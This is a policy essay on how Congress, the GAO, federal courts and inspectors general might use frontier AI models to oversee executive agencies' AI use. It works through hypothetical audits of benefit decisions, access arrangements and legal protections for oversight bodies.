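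There appears to be no public report of Congress or the GAO using a frontier model before its release, or having a model like Mythos at any time. Congress has had briefings instead. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reports that in April 2026 each company gave House Homeland Security Committee staff a classified briefing on its new cyber models. At the time, both companies were working to get the models to federal agencies. When the government cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, members of the House had to write to the administration to ask why, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo.

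### Auditing two million decisions

An invented example shows what a capable model could add to an audit. Suppose a benefits agency uses AI to decide two million claims a year, and 1 in 10,000 of its decisions is unlawful. The GAO's auditors don't know which ones. If they read *n* records chosen at random, their chance of finding at least one unlawful decision is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

where *p* is the share of decisions that are unlawful, here 0.0001. For a 95% chance, they have to read 29,956 records. At ten minutes each, that takes about 5,000 staff hours, so three auditors working 40 hours a week would need more than nine months.

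Now suppose the auditors have a model that reads all two million decisions and flags the suspicious ones. It flags 180 of the 200 unlawful decisions, along with some lawful ones. The auditors then pick decisions at random from those flagged.

| Method | Records flagged | Records to read for a 95% chance of finding one | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample without a model | None | 29,956 | 4,993 |
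| Model that wrongly flags 1 in 100 lawful decisions | 20,178 | 335 | 56 |
| Model that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 lawful decisions | 2,180 | 35 | 6 |

Even the worse model cuts the auditors' reading by about 99%. If each record is 2,000 tokens long and the model writes 100 tokens about it, having the model read every record would cost about $125,000 at the price Glasswing partners paid for Mythos Preview. The GAO could easily afford that.

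The model is much less useful for proving that an agency did nothing wrong. It missed 20 unlawful decisions in this example, and the auditors would have to read nearly 300,000 unflagged records for a 95% chance of finding one of them. The missed decisions may also have something in common, such as a legal mistake that the model makes too. The auditors might then report that the agency follows the law when it doesn't.

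An ordinary model may be good enough to read simple claim forms. A frontier model would help more if the agency's system writes long, plausible justifications, because a weaker model might accept bad ones. The auditors could also rerun a rejected claim with only the claimant's address changed to see whether the decision changes. They would need the same version of the model that the agency used, with the same instructions, which is one of the better practical arguments for parity of access.

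*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* makes a more general version of this argument. Agencies need expertise to solve technical problems, but that expertise makes their work harder for Congress and the courts to understand. Overseers have responded by checking whether agencies followed the right procedure, and the procedures have multiplied. One recent revision of an air-pollution standard took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page preamble to change a single number. If AI makes large records much easier to question, Congress could test an agency's evidence and assumptions instead of only confirming that the paperwork exists.

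The article notes that federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". It proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each AI system they use in official actions, recording its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. In the hypothetical audit, the GAO would need such a dossier to know which decisions it can meaningfully compare. If the agency changed its model in March, the GAO could learn little about June's decisions from a January sample.

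### If the agency withholds its logs

Without any logs, the auditors have no chance of finding anything, whichever model they use. Partial disclosure may be worse, because the agency will get a clean report if it hands over 1,999,800 lawful decisions and leaves out the 200 unlawful ones. The auditors could compare the number of logs with the number of payments and rejection letters the agency sent, but they would need records of those payments and letters that the agency hadn't also edited.

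The executive branch may refuse to cooperate with the GAO. Moynihan reports in *Congress Fights Back...Against Congress* that the White House said it would no longer cooperate with GAO investigations into whether it was breaking the law. In November 2026, Senator Gary Peters accused the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) of refusing to cooperate with several audits, and FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn't be a White House 'lackey'* describes this as a common tactic across the administration. The GAO's right to sue is weaker against OMB than it looks, because OMB's director can exempt some of the records by certification.

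The auditors might seek the records from the AI company instead, since the GAO can subpoena contractors for records that a law or agreement entitles it to see. But government contracts often require the company to keep no data, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (July 2026), in which case the agency has the only copy.

Congress's power over funding might help with these problems, but a better model doesn't help with any of them. Congress could fund an agency's AI system only on the condition that the agency logs every decision and sends the GAO copies as it goes along, before anyone knows which decisions will be embarrassing.

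### Who in Congress should get the model?

"Congress" could mean all 535 members and their staffs, the party leaders, the committees, or support agencies such as the GAO and the Congressional Research Service. A good way to compare them is to ask, as Tyler Cowen did on Marginal Revolution in 2023, whether any member of the House could simply visit the AI and whether a president could veto a particular person's access.

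| Recipient | Risk of leaks | Advantage for incumbents | Partisan use | Exposure to an executive veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member | High | Large | Constant | Low for any one member, but the executive could call the whole grant unsafe |
| Party leaders | Fairly low | Moderate | Very likely | High for the opposition's leaders |
| Committees with minority rights | Moderate | Small, if limited to inquiries | Likely, but each side can watch the other | Moderate |
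| Support agencies | Low | Very small | Low under a neutral head | The president nominates the GAO's head |

Giving every member access would treat them equally, but security would depend on the least careful of 535 offices. Cowen compared it to putting every representative on the Intelligence Committee. The Washington Post describes a staff member of Representative Anna Paulina Luna who pasted a chatbot's answer, including its time stamp, into the public summary of an amendment. Another Republican aide loaded years of text messages into a personal Claude account. Neither aide leaked a secret, but both incidents show how casually some offices use AI.

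Incumbents would benefit too. One aide told the newspaper that Claude runs his office's budget for mail and advertisements to constituents, a budget that challengers don't have. Wide access also creates work for others. The Next Web reports that AI-drafted bills are already overloading the office that helps House members write legislation.

Party leaders are few enough to protect, but they also recruit candidates and raise money for elections, and they would be tempted to use a model that is good at strategy for that work. An administration could offer the model to its own party's leaders and find a security reason to refuse the other party's.

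Committees are better placed because they can act on what they find. They can subpoena more documents, call the responsible official to testify and recommend cutting the programme's budget. The minority would need its own right to question the model. Cowen wondered which legal entity would count as "the party in opposition", and whether someone might start a small party just to get access. This is fairly easy to settle in Congress, because each committee already has a ranking member, who is its senior minority member.

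Congress's support agencies have the fewest reasons to misuse a model, since their staff don't run for election. The GAO should be the main recipient because its protocols also give equal status to requests from committee chairs and ranking members. It would run the model on its own secure system, answer questions from both sides of a committee, and check the model's work before anyone accuses an official of wrongdoing.

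The executive could still interfere with all four. Executive agencies issue the security clearances that congressional and GAO staff need for classified work. The June order lets officials help choose trusted partners, and even the $1 offer to Congress came through an agency that answers to the president. Congress can reduce this dependence by buying models directly from developers. It should also give a few committees separate access to a different company's model, so that no single developer or comptroller general could cut off every investigator in Congress.

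### Logs, flags and whistleblowers

Forethought's July article proposes several ways to help Congress oversee the government's use of AI. Agencies would log their use of AI comprehensively, and the logs would be designated as federal records. Suspicious behaviour by an AI system would automatically trigger an alert to an oversight body, such as a congressional committee. National security employees would get more freedom to report abuses to Congress, and the GAO would get more capacity to audit AI used in national security. Forethought also wants training, custom tools and technical experts for the legislature and the courts.

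The logs matter most because the hypothetical audit can't begin without them. Classifying them as federal records would make it illegal to destroy them at will, but wouldn't require anyone to send them to Congress. A separate law covers the records of the president and his closest staff. Congress would have to specify by statute who outside the executive branch gets a copy of the logs, and when.

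Automatic alerts could reach Congress while there is still time to stop an agency's action, but whoever sets the threshold decides what Congress sees. If a system flags 1 in 100 lawful decisions by mistake, two million lawful decisions produce 20,000 false alarms, and a committee with three staff will soon stop reading them. The alerts should go first to the GAO, which could sort them with its own model. An agency that wanted to hide something might also change the alert system, and an employee would probably notice this before an auditor did. Whistleblowers will therefore still be useful after agencies automate their work, as long as some human employees remain.

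Forethought thinks AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people, because they write down their reasoning as they work. This does give auditors more evidence, but the written reasoning may not always show why a system acted as it did, so auditors should also check whether its actions complied with the law.

### Approval before deployment

O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes that Congress act earlier, by banning the executive from using AI for certain sensitive purposes unless a statute allows it. These purposes might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the deployment of troops at home. To use AI for one of them, the president would send Congress a proposal describing the system, its safeguards, its users and its test results. After negotiation, Congress would vote on an ordinary bill permitting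 only that system.

Congress would approve testing and development in advance, because agencies would otherwise have nothing to propose. It would also approve narrow AI systems in advance, because they are unlikely to replace large numbers of civil servants. Officials who deliberately broke the ban and companies that deliberately helped them would face civil and criminal penalties.

O'Keefe compares this to the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. The Senate doesn't confirm every clerk, because one bad clerk can do only limited harm. But if a single AI system did the work of a whole department, its design would matter at least as much as who led the department.

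The scheme's main strength is that an agency needs Congress's approval before it deploys its system, so it has to disclose enough to win a vote. An agency that has already deployed can withhold the logs and wait for a lawsuit. Congress can also make the permission lapse if the agency stops reporting. Using ordinary legislation avoids the constitutional problem raised in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), where the Supreme Court ruled that one chamber can't cancel an executive decision by its own vote.

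O'Keefe accepts gridlock as a reasonable concern. If only a tenth of the 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory needed approval, Congress would have about 45 proposals to consider. It could bundle them into the annual defence bill, but then few members would read them. Party loyalty might also lead a hostile chamber to reject a good system to embarrass the president, or a friendly Congress to approve a dangerous one without much thought. The Justice Department would also have to prosecute the executive's own employees. Companies might be more careful, because a later administration could prosecute them.

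To do this work, Congress would need its own experts. O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office with majority, minority and shared nonpartisan staff, secure computers, and a place where members could try prototypes. He thinks Congress would be unwise to depend on executive bodies such as the Commerce Department's testing centre. The office would still rely heavily on other people's tests, but its staff could judge the quality of those tests. It would be a useful second place to put a frontier model, alongside the GAO, because the law would require it to include minority staff.

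### A legal guarantee of access

Congress could also guarantee its own access by statute. Under the simplest statute, whenever a developer gave an executive department an unreleased model for the department's ordinary work, the developer would have to offer the GAO the same version on the same day, with enough computing power to use it. Short safety tests by the Commerce Department's centre could be exempt, as long as the testers used the model for nothing else.

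A company might object to being told whom to supply, but Congress could avoid some of that argument by putting the condition on departments instead. A spending bill could bar departments from using their funds to operate a frontier model unless its developer has offered the GAO equal access. The rule would apply even if the developer provided the model free, because departments pay their staff from the same funds. *Bowsher* shouldn't be an obstacle, since the GAO would examine the executive's work, not direct it.

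An official could be right to withhold a model from auditors as too dangerous if it writes exploits or designs weapons, and the GAO could then read its logs instead. But danger is a poor reason to withhold a model that drafts contracts or decides claims.

The president can veto any of these proposals. Forethought observes that Congress has to pass military and intelligence bills every year, and that adding a provision to one of them is easier than passing a new law. A president who dislikes the provision then has to sign the bill or reject the military's budget authority along with it. A separate access bill would have very little chance of becoming law before 2029.

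### The fight over the comptroller general

The case for giving the GAO a frontier model depends on the agency staying independent. In 2025, the administration tried to install a team from the Department of Government Efficiency there (Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tests Congress' Willingness to Protect Its Own Watchdogs* (2025)). House Republicans proposed halving the GAO's budget and barring it from suing over withheld money unless the majority agreed, according to Moynihan. Its present budget is more than $900 million, so it has evidently escaped the cut.

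America First Legal, a conservative group, has also sued, arguing that the GAO exercises executive power and belongs to the executive branch. The Freedom of the Press Foundation calls the lawsuit a long shot but warns that its success would put the GAO under more presidential control. Letting the GAO approve or block agencies' AI systems would strengthen America First Legal's argument, which is another reason not to do so.

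The most serious threat came after the midterms, when President Trump nominated Eric Ueland as comptroller general for a 15-year term on 16 November 2026. Ueland is a deputy director of OMB, which the GAO has repeatedly found to have withheld money unlawfully. He also oversaw the dismantling of the US Agency for International Development, which the GAO is investigating (Marketplace's *Here's why you should care who leads the Government Accountability Office*, 2026). A Senate committee advanced the nomination by 8 votes to 7 on 1 December, and the full Senate has yet to vote (FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland's nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*).

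By law, a commission of ten members of Congress recommends at least three candidates for comptroller general. RedState's *Schumer Melts Down After Trump Ignores Democrats, Makes Long-Awaited Move* (2026), citing Roll Call, reports that the commission's six Republicans sent the White House three names, including Ueland's. RedState argues that the statute doesn't explicitly require the two parties to agree, but former comptrollers general Gene Dodaro and David Walker say it requires the commission to draw up the list jointly. The Republican senator Lisa Murkowski complained that the commission had never met to select any names, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump's Last-Minute Scramble Sparks GOP Fury*. *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee as Senate tees up year-end confirmation vote* (Heckman, 2026) reports that another Republican, Thom Tillis, has kept Ueland out of a group vote on nominees.

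The GAO's reports persuade both parties only while both believe its leadership is neutral. Dodaro won confirmation by unanimous consent in 2010. Ueland told senators that he would not be "a plant, a stooge, a lackey for anybody", and promised to consult the GAO's lawyers about when to recuse himself. He may mean it, but 540 former employees warned in an open letter against his nomination that if one side sees the leadership as partisan, "even the strongest evidence becomes easy to dismiss". Russell Vought, OMB's director and Ueland's boss, already dismisses the GAO as "hyper partisan".

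The rules that protect a good comptroller general from removal would also protect a bad one. Walker told Marketplace that Congress can remove a comptroller general only for specific reasons, and only by impeachment or a joint resolution that the president signs. If the Senate confirms Ueland in December, he could stay in office until the end of 2041. A comptroller general who wanted to help the White House could do so without falsifying anything, by giving the committee's questions the lowest priority or telling OMB which records the model was searching.

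A developer or Congress should therefore give the GAO a model only on the condition that ranking members can submit questions and get the full answers, career staff run the model, and both parties can see how long each request has waited. These conditions would place little burden on a neutral comptroller general.

### After the midterms

Democrats won at least 54 Senate seats and about 255 House seats in November, according to *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026). They take over in January 2027. AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* reports that party leaders have signalled they will spend Trump's last two years investigating senior members of his administration. The committees will therefore have a much stronger motive to use their existing powers.

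The election didn't give Democrats the votes to overcome a veto. Overriding one takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes, so Democrats would need up to 13 Republicans in the Senate and about 35 in the House. They would also need two-thirds of the Senate to convict an official the House had impeached.

Congress can make some changes without the president's signature. The Senate's new leaders could ask the sergeant at arms to approve AI agents for a few committees, running on an isolated system with records the committees have already subpoenaed. Both parties might support this. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told an interviewer that the Senate has "some crazy rules" about AI and that he would like to use it much more. The committees should pay the ordinary price for the models, because they will soon be investigating some of the companies that sell them.

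Democrats may become less enthusiastic about oversight under the next Democratic president. Republicans will be in the minority in 2027, when Congress decides who may question a model, so they will have good reason to ask that the minority party have that right. If Congress grants it, whichever party is in opposition in 2029 will still be able to use the model.

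## Courts and inspectors general

Federal judges keep their jobs whichever party wins an election, and they can order a cabinet secretary to stop what a department is doing. But they can act only on cases that people bring, and they depend mostly on the evidence the litigants supply. Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal departments, can demand almost any record their department holds, but they can't order it to change anything, and the president can dismiss them. Judges and inspectors general therefore each meet only part of a criterion based on power to constrain the executive.

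### What a frontier model could do for a judge

A judge with two or three law clerks may have to rule on a record of 100,000 pages. A frontier model could find the passages that contradict a government brief, and the judge could check each one against the original. The model could also help the judge assess technical claims. If an agency tells the court that it will take six months to correct a software fault, few judges could tell whether this is true, but a model that reads code well might trace the fault to a single rule.

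Time matters most when someone asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops the government's action until the court decides the case. The judge may have only days to rule, and people may be losing their income in the meantime.

The software example also shows the main danger. If the judge questions a model in private, the agency can't respond to what the model wrote, though it might have a good response, such as that twelve other programmes rely on the same rule. For this reason, American judicial ethics generally forbid judges to investigate disputed facts on their own. A federal court can instead appoint its own expert, whom both sides may question. The expert could run the model, give both sides the questions and answers, and let them try questions of their own. This takes longer than a private query, but a judge who only wants to search documents that both sides already have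 could do so without the expert.

Confidentiality is another problem, because courts hold sealed evidence and trade secrets, and a leaked draft of a merger ruling could move share prices. The company that supplies the model may also be a party to the case. Anthropic has sued the government over its exclusion from federal use, so a judge in that case who consulted Claude would be using one party's product. Consulting ChatGPT would be little better, since one of Anthropic's competitors makes it.

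The government would be a worse intermediary than either company, because it is a party to so many federal cases. If courts got a frontier model through an executive purchasing deal, like the $1 offer of Claude, or through the White House's partner list, the government could influence which AI the judge has in its own cases. Courts, like Congress, should buy their models directly, run them on machines the judiciary controls, and keep a second supplier for cases that involve the first.

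### Guidance and errors

The federal courts have an AI task force of judges, court executives, and IT and chambers staff, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Courts Launch AI Task Force to Draft New Guidance*. On 31 July 2025 it sent the whole judiciary interim guidance, which the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts described to the Senate as general, non-technical suggestions on how to use, buy and secure AI tools. The guidance allows judges and their staff to use AI. There appears to be no public report of a federal court getting a frontier model before its release.

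In October 2025, federal judges Henry Wingate of Mississippi and Julien Xavier Neals of New Jersey (Murph, 2026, *Guardrails First*) admitted that their staff had used AI to draft orders containing errors. The orders misidentified people and misquoted state law. Both judges told the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee that the drafts had skipped their chambers' usual review.

People in Wingate's and Neals's chambers could have caught the mistakes, but nobody checked the orders before they went out. A newer model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but the remaining ones would be harder to spot, and staff might check less carefully because the model was usually right. A court that gets a frontier model will need a stricter review than the one these drafts skipped.

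Many judges already use AI. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, emailed a random sample of 502 federal judges and received 112 replies. More than half of those who replied used AI at least occasionally. The low response rate makes it hard to say how common AI use is. If none of the judges who didn't reply use AI, the share of the whole sample that does could be as low as 11%.

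The answers about training are more worrying. Thomsen reports in *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* that 61.1% of the judges had not been offered training or didn't know whether they had. Of those offered training, 73.8% attended. About a third of the judges allowed AI in their chambers, and nearly a quarter had no official policy.

Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas who co-wrote the survey, said in MLex's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption* that the 94 federal judicial districts have "basically 94 independent IT departments". In Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags*, he called the courts "woefully deficient" in vetting AI platforms. A developer could not reasonably trust 94 departments to guard a model that can break into computers. It would be safer to give the model to one small technical office within the judiciary, which any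 judge could ask for help with a case.

### Should courts adopt AI faster than the executive?

O'Keefe and colleagues write that if AI inherently favours the executive, keeping the constitutional balance may require AI to advance faster in the other branches, "especially the judiciary". The worry is that automated agencies will act too quickly for judges to stop them.

How much a faster judge would help depends on how much of the total time the judge's work takes. Suppose a ruling on a preliminary injunction takes 30 days. The parties need 16 days to write their briefs and argue the case, and the judge needs 14 to read the record and write the decision. A model that halves the judge's time shortens the total to 23 days. To save much more, the court would have to give the parties less time, and a claimant without a good model might not keep up. If the agency's system can finish the challenged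 action in an afternoon, a ruling would come too late to prevent it whether it took 23 days or 30.

Rules that slow the executive down can do more. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that officials must offer people a hearing before cutting off their welfare payments. Under such a rule, an AI system can decide in a second, but nobody loses money until after the hearing. In 1976, the Court declined to require the same for disability benefits, though Congress could still do so by statute.

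AI could also make court orders more effective. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI systems could be designed to comply with these orders automatically. An injunction might then reach every copy of a system within minutes, whereas a large department staffed by people can take weeks to change what it does. The executive would have to accept such a design, so Congress would probably need to require it.

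Courts may need AI even if the executive never uses it. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to become "consumers of law" that sign contracts and sometimes sue. If lawsuits cost almost nothing to prepare, courts could face far more of them, and judges would need help to keep up.

None of this justifies letting a model decide cases. Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), which Kolt cites, found that a model's reading of a legal text could change with the wording of the question. A claimant might then lose because of how a clerk phrased a prompt. Another risk is that judges will use models to do the executive's work. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether courts should still defer to an agency's expertise once AI gives the courts similar expertise. A judge could reasonably use a model to find a study that the agency ignored,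 but a judge who replaced the agency's pollution limit with one the model suggested would be taking over the agency's job.

Courts should therefore adopt AI quickly for searching records and managing cases, but slowly for anything that affects who wins. They should not try to match the executive's pace. People obey courts partly because they can check the reasons judges give, and a few more orders like those of 2025 would do more harm than a week's delay.

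### The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has a better claim to early access than other courts. It decides whether the government may monitor people for foreign intelligence purposes, and the chief justice picks its eleven judges from the federal district courts. It already works with secret material in secure premises, and its legal staff hold security clearances. Giving a dangerous model to this court would involve much less risk of theft than giving it to all 94 federal districts.

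The court also needs the help more, because it usually hears only from the government. In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. The court had approved all four applications without an opposing lawyer there to challenge them.

A model could compare each application with the FBI's file and list the facts the application left out. The judges would need the file to do this, but the law lets them ask the government for more information. The objection to private research is weaker here, since the target can't respond to the government's evidence either. The court can appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government in important cases, and those lawyers should be able to use the same model.

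Keeping the executive out of the arrangement would be hard. The model would have to run on a classified system, and executive agencies run most of those. The NSA, whose surveillance the court reviews, also decides which models the June 2026 order covers. If the NSA supplied the court's model, it could learn which parts of an application the judges doubted. The court would need its own copy, on machines its staff control. Even then, access for this court would help only with surveillance, because it has no say over government spending, benefits or most other uses of AI.

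### Inspectors general and their dismissal

Congress created the modern system of inspectors general in 1978, after Watergate. The Inspector General Act entitles them to their agency's records and lets them subpoena documents from outside the government. They investigate waste, fraud and illegal conduct, take confidential complaints from staff, refer suspected crimes to prosecutors and report to Congress. Their staff often work in the agency's building, whereas the GAO may have to wait 40 days and then sue to get an agency's records.

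Inspectors general are not very independent. Liberal Currents' *Guardrails for Democracy* explains that the president appoints about half of them with the Senate's consent, and the heads of smaller agencies appoint the rest. All of them work under the general supervision of their agency's head. When a Senate-confirmed post falls vacant, an acting official can fill it for 210 days, or 300 if the vacancy came early in a new presidency. After that, the post stays empty until the president nominates someone, so a president who dislikes oversight can keep it empty by not nominating anyone.

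On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, by the count in Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can't be reinstated despite Trump's 'obvious' law breaking, court decides* (2025). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, they learned of it from a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities". Their agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings.

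Trump also dismissed inspectors general in his first term. In response, Congress passed a law in 2022 that requires a president to give it 30 days' notice before dismissing one, with "detailed and case-specific reasons" (quoted in Law & Crime). He gave neither in 2025, and eight of the dismissed inspectors sued. That September, Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that he had broken the law but refused to reinstate them. According to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025), she reasoned that losing 30 days in office was not irreparable harm, even if the notice rule was constitutional. If she had reinstated them, Trump could also have sent the notice and dismissed them again a month later.

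Reyes left open whether the inspectors could get other remedies, such as back pay, and paused the case until the Supreme Court ruled on a related one. In July 2026, she told both sides to prepare requests for a ruling without a trial. By then, the inspectors had been out of office for almost 18 months, and the 2022 law had neither given Congress warning of their removal nor kept any of them in office.

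### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

The related case, *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), concerned the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates competition and consumer protection. A statute allowed the president to dismiss its commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June, the Supreme Court struck down that protection by six votes to three, holding that a president must be able to dismiss at will those who exercise executive power for him. It overruled whatever was left of a 1935 precedent that had allowed Congress to protect the commissioners. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it upheld similar protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve.

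The ruling didn't directly change the position of inspectors general, because the president could already dismiss them for any reason he was willing to explain. It matters more for reforms like the one Liberal Currents proposed before the ruling, in which Congress would give inspectors general fixed terms and let the president dismiss them only for cause. Congress may still be able to do this if inspectors general don't exercise executive power.

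Inspectors general have a fairly good case that they do not exercise executive power. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Supreme Court wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties. Inspectors general mostly examine their own agencies and recommend changes. The Court also accepted that some offices have no executive power, and cited a passage in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that likens investigative powers to those Congress could give its own committees. But inspectors general also conduct criminal investigations and subpoena private companies, which looks more like executive work.

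It is also unclear which officials the ruling covers. Bednar (2026), in *Slaughter's Silence*, thinks the soundest reading limits it to principal officers, such as the heads of agencies. Inspectors general work under agency heads, so they are arguably "inferior officers". But Bednar points out that Chief Justice Roberts wrote repeatedly of the president's "subordinates", which could include almost anyone. An older precedent lets Congress restrict the dismissal of inferior officers whom department heads appoint. That would protect the inspectors general of small agencies more than those of the large departments, whom the president appoints.

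The next test may be the case of two immigration judges the administration dismissed, claiming the attorney general can dismiss inferior officers without restriction. Bloomberg Law's *Immigration Judges Get Full Federal Circuit Review of DOJ Firing* (2026) reported in June that a full federal appeals court would hear the case. Until the courts decide, anyone who gives an inspector general a frontier model should assume that the president can replace the inspector at any time.

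### Access through the department

An inspector general who relies on a model run by the department does not have independent access, however honest the department's administrators are. Using a model the department already runs is the cheapest option, but the department could read the investigators' questions or switch the model off, just as agencies cut inspectors general off from their networks in January 2025.

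Inspectors general can keep their questions hidden from the departments they oversee by contracting directly with an AI developer, especially if the model runs on their own machines. The Inspector General Act allows such contracts when they have the money. The developer could still give in to pressure from a department, since it may sell far more to the department than to the inspector general.

The contract also needs a budget that the department can't take back. Many inspectors general already have their own line in the federal budget, and they can tell Congress if the president proposes too little. But the White House budget office still controls when agencies may spend the money, and could withhold it.

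Reporting to Congress can make an interruption public, though it can't keep the model running. The 2022 law did this badly because it relied on the president to announce his own action. A better rule would require the developer to notify the relevant committees within a day if anyone restricts the inspector's access.

Inspectors general should have all three protections, and Congress could make career staff responsible for the model and its logs so that both stay in place when the inspector leaves. This would probably be more likely to survive a court challenge than protecting the inspector's job. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for how agencies work. Still, none of this helps if the new inspector general is loyal to the president and tells the staff to investigate something else.

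### A system that wrongly stops benefits

Suppose a federal agency uses an AI system to review disability benefits. After an update, the system treats any three-month gap in a person's medical records as a sign of recovery. It stops payments to 1,000 people every working day, 200 of whom are still entitled to them. Something similar happened in Michigan between 2013 and 2015, when an automated system wrongly accused tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud.

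Each claimant sees only one letter and may think it is an isolated mistake. The agency's staff might notice the pattern, but they may be afraid to report it. Bednar cites a recent survey in which only 22.5% of federal employees were confident they could report a suspected violation without retaliation. In 2024, 72% had said they could do so without fear. The inspector general may therefore hear about the problem first from angry claimants.

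After 20 working days, the agency has stopped 20,000 payments, 4,000 of them wrongly. If the inspector's staff can get the files, they don't need a frontier model to discover that something is wrong. Since one decision in five is wrongful, a random sample of ten files has an 89% chance of including at least one wrongful decision.

The staff need the model to find the cause and everyone it affected. At ten minutes each, reading all 20,000 files would take them about 3,300 hours. If the model picks out 5,000 files with a three-month gap, they can check those in about 830 hours. A good model is useful here when the dates appear only in scanned letters and doctors' notes. If the dates were in neat columns, an ordinary database search would be enough. The staff could also rerun some cases on the agency's system with the gap filled in, to confirm that the gap caused the refusal.

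The inspector general can't restart the payments, but a clear report might be enough to persuade the agency's head to do so. Otherwise, claimants have to go to court, where judges usually expect them to have finished the agency's own appeals first.

A claimant who sues alone may win relief only for herself. Liberal Currents explains that the Supreme Court has stopped lower courts from issuing nationwide injunctions in individual cases. When 22 states and the District of Columbia sued over a federal demand for food-aid recipients' data, they won an injunction, but it did not protect people in the 28 states that complied. To protect all 4,000 people, the claimants' lawyers would probably need a class action, a single case on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. They would have to show that the members share a common problem, and the inspector general's report would be excellent evidence.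 Federal courts can generally admit the findings of an official investigation in civil cases, though the agency could dispute them.

| Stage | Who can see the fault | Who can stop it | What a frontier model adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First letters | Each claimant sees one case; agency staff may see more | The agency's head | Help for claimants who want to appeal |
| Inspector general's inquiry | The inspector's staff, if they get the files | The agency's head | The shared cause and a list of those affected |
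| Lawsuit | The parties and the judge | The judge, for the people in the case | A faster search of the record; a test of the agency's technical claims through a court expert |
| After the ruling | The inspector's staff and the claimants' lawyers | The judge, who can hold officials in contempt | A check that the agency has restored every payment |

The court's model is useful mainly because it saves time. If it lets the judge rule seven working days sooner, 1,400 fewer people wrongly lose their payments. But the judge can't rule until someone notices the pattern and sues. If only one of the two could have a frontier model, the inspector general's office should get it, as long as the office has its own contract and budget.

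The president might dismiss the inspector general on the twentieth day, when the list of 4,000 people is finished but unpublished. An acting replacement could then withhold it. The claimants' lawyers could ask the court to order the agency to hand over the same files, but they would first need a reason to suspect a common fault. If this delayed the ruling by 60 working days, another 12,000 people would wrongly lose their benefits. The inspector's staff should therefore publish their findings as they go, starting with a short notice in the first week that the system may be misreading gaps in medical records.
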